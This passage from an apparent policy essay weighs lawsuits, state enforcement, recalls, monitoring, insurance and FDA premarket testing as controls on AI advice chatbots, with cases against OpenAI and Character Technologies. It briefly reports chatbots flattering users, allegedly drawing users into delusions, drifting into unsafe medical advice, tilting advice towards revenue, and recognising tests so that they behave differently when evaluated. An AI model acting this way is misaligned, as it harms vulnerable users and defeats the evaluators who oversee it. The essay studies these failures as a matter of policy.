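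| Eight more states against OpenAI | Various dates | October 2026 | No judgment |

Families can move quickly: Gordon's mother sued about two months after he died. But relatives could see that something terrible had happened, and they often had the conversations to show a lawyer. Jacob Irwin's mother obtained his chat transcripts after he developed delusions that put him in hospital for 63 days, according to Good Morning America. When she asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong, it "admitted to multiple critical failures". That admission is weak evidence, because a chatbot can write a plausible confession to almost anything, but the transcripts are much more useful.

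### Attorneys general

A state attorney general can act for everyone in the state without waiting for one person to bring a perfect case. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of promoting ChatGPT as trustworthy, including for managing health, without disclosing in the advertisements that it makes mistakes. Florida can win under its consumer law by proving either deception or unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. To support its defective design claim, the state can try to show that a safer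 design was feasible. Florida also alleges that OpenAI did too little safety testing, so a court may have to decide, years after launch, what tests the company should have run beforehand.

The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. But much of what Florida wants OpenAI to do concerns warnings, advertising and parental consent for collecting young children's data, and OpenAI could do most of that without changing how ChatGPT answers a question about chest pain.

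Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A court order imposing that restriction would amount to an entry control on the developer.

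OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Levy, 2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate the teen version OpenAI introduced in August. The states doubt that this version is safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections do not work as intended.

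Coordinated state lawsuits can change a product. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, and in August 2026 it agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. At that pace, the eight states would settle with OpenAI in the summer of 2029, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced its models several times. The threat of a lawsuit can bring change sooner. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, while the cases against it were still unresolved.

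Recalls should be faster, because they aim to fix or remove the product. A medical device maker can often carry one out by sending users a software update. But the FDA's recall powers don't cover a general-purpose chatbot that falls outside its device rules. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update without an order from any regulator.

### Harms that never reach court

Two of the weaknesses that Shavell identified in liability are that some injurers escape suit and some firms cannot pay. Both matter less in the lawsuits against OpenAI than they would for a typical start-up. A family could hardly overlook the harm in these cases, and OpenAI can pay, since Florida puts its value at more than $850 billion.

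Suppose a chatbot's bad advice costs 1,000 tenants $1,500 each, or $1.5 million. If one in 20 realises that the advice was wrong, and one in ten of those makes a successful claim, the deployer pays five people a total of $7,500, which is 0.5% of the harm. A class action could combine the claims, but someone would first have to notice the pattern, and the tenants' cases may differ too much. Even if all 1,000 tenants won, a deployer that is a start-up might be unable to pay them.

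An attorney general could still pursue the start-up, but a state with limited staff will often pursue a company with millions of users instead. The start-up may have closed before the state acts against it.

### Harms nobody thought to test for

Enforcement can also uncover dangers that the entry test did not cover. Allan Brooks had used ChatGPT for more than two years when, he alleges, it changed without warning and drew him into delusions (Fortune, 2025). In another case, a man killed his mother, and the family's lawyers say ChatGPT had encouraged him to see her as a threat. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report that she had never used ChatGPT herself, so a test that measures only what happens to users would leave out people like her.

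In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Brooks's lawyers call what happened to him "the predictable result" of OpenAI's design choices and accuse the company of cutting safety testing short. If they are right, a better exam could have caught some of the problems. An exam could also look for the failure that Winters, a Florida pastor, describes. According to eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, he says ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but in later conversations dropped that advice and played down symptoms of a blood clot in his lungs. Tests with simulated users have found chatbots becoming less safe in much the same way.

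Cases like these can improve the next exam. An examiner can now test a system overnight on the transcripts that Moore and colleagues collected, but only because real people had those conversations first.

### Monitoring

Monitoring for harm is continuous and doesn't depend on a victim suing. The simplest form is a duty to report incidents. American medical device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. No similar duty covers most chatbots that give advice. Even a good reporting rule would miss a tenant who accepts too little compensation after bad advice from a chatbot, because neither she nor the deployer would know there was anything to report.

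Reviewing a random sample of conversations can find users affected by a fault. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day and a new fault affects one in 1,000. Experts who read 1,000 random conversations a day have a 63% chance of seeing the fault on the first day and a 95% chance within three days, assuming they recognise it. If each conversation takes five minutes to read, the service needs about ten full-time reviewers. A start-up with 100 conversations a day could read them all with one reviewer, but the same fault would appear only about once every ten days.

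Reviewers would read about people's illnesses and debts, so the deployer would need to tell users about the review and remove names. Reviewers would also be unable to see facts that a user left out, as were the physicians who checked Doctronic's renewals.

Automated measurement can cover far more conversations. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 of 900 million users. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, but the company can examine their conversations more closely without waiting for a relative to find a transcript.

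Insurance could make careful monitoring profitable if careful deployers pay lower premiums. But an insurer saves money only on harms that lead to claims. Suppose a chatbot causes $1 million of harm a year and victims claim only $100,000. A monitoring programme that halves the harm saves the public $500,000 and the insurer $50,000. If the programme costs $200,000, it is worth having, but the insurer won't pay for it. A small deployer may not have cover, because insurers can now add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business policies.

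### Should the FDA accept more uncertainty at launch?

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for more monitoring afterwards. Besides repeating its original tests, a company might have independent clinicians review real conversations and watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asked whether AI supervisors could do some of this work.

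Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, wants the agency to accept the trade and urged companies to answer this question above all others. It argues that a study before launch covers one version of the product and one group of patients, while monitoring follows the product as it changes and can find failures that no study predicted. Monitoring may also keep good companies in business, since paying for a study can bankrupt them before they have any customers.

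One objection is that monitoring starts only after people are exposed. Suppose a service handles 10,000 consultations a month, one in 1,000 is harmful, and monitoring takes a month to find the fault, by which time ten people have been harmed. A year-long study before launch could have prevented that, but would have delayed 120,000 consultations. The delay seems worse if the service recommends acne creams and the harm is a rash, but the study may well be worth the wait if the service adjusts insulin and the harm is a fatal overdose. The FDA's grid is a sensible basis for deciding which services need a study first, because it accounts for how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone.

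Monitoring is also easier to abandon than a study completed before launch, because a start-up that runs short of money can stop paying reviewers. Innolitics says that any serious manufacturer would monitor its product anyway. If so, relaxing the entry test in exchange for monitoring gains the FDA little from serious manufacturers and leaves it with less protection against the others. A less thorough entry test can also weaken the monitoring, because the test results are the baseline for judging whether the product has become worse.

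The trade is therefore safest when a wrong answer does limited harm, the first exam is still good enough to serve as a baseline, and the deployer has set aside money for monitoring. The regulator must also be willing to withdraw a product that patients depend on. The FDA has not yet adopted a policy.

### Which control finds each failure first?

The table compares the controls for each kind of failure, and adds harms that nobody anticipated.

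| Failure | Control likely to find it first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Test before launch | Good: exams measure this directly, while Betterment's coding errors lasted about three years |
| Unsafe answer to a single question | Test before launch, for known dangers | Good: risky questions expose it quickly, while Nelson's parents sued almost a year after the advice |
| Drift over a long conversation | Simulated users before launch, then sampled review | Moderate: simulations found drift within about ten turns, but no known study has compared them with monitoring of the same product |
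| Flattery | Test before launch, if it measures flattery | Moderate: OpenAI's launch tests missed it and users noticed within a weekend |
| Advice tilted towards revenue | Test with the deployer's real instructions | Good: researchers found it experimentally, while Schwab's settlement took years |
| Different behaviour during a test | Review of real conversations | Weak: models can recognise tests, but there is no known enforcement case |
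| Fault that arrives with an update | Repeat test before release | Moderate: Anthropic's own tests found that newer models had regressed |
| Harm nobody anticipated | Users, relatives and incident reports | Moderate: the delusion cases show that it happens, but not how often people miss it |

In each of these rows, something other than a lawsuit reveals the harm first. By the time someone sues, the user, a relative or the company has usually noticed it already. Lawsuits are more useful for compensating victims, obtaining internal documents and giving companies a reason to run the other checks. That last effect is hard to measure because nobody sees the harms that a company prevented for fear of being sued.

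The table compares separate cases, and no known study has put similar AI advisers under different controls and counted the harm. The closest evidence comes from medical devices. Lee and colleagues found more recalls among AI devices without reported clinical validation, which favours requiring evidence before launch. But Rogers found that harm reports fell when the FDA relaxed its checks on some established devices and their makers lost legal protection. Liability would probably work less well for AI advisers than for those devices, because patients and doctors often notice when a device fails, whereas a tenant may never learn that the advice she received was wrong.
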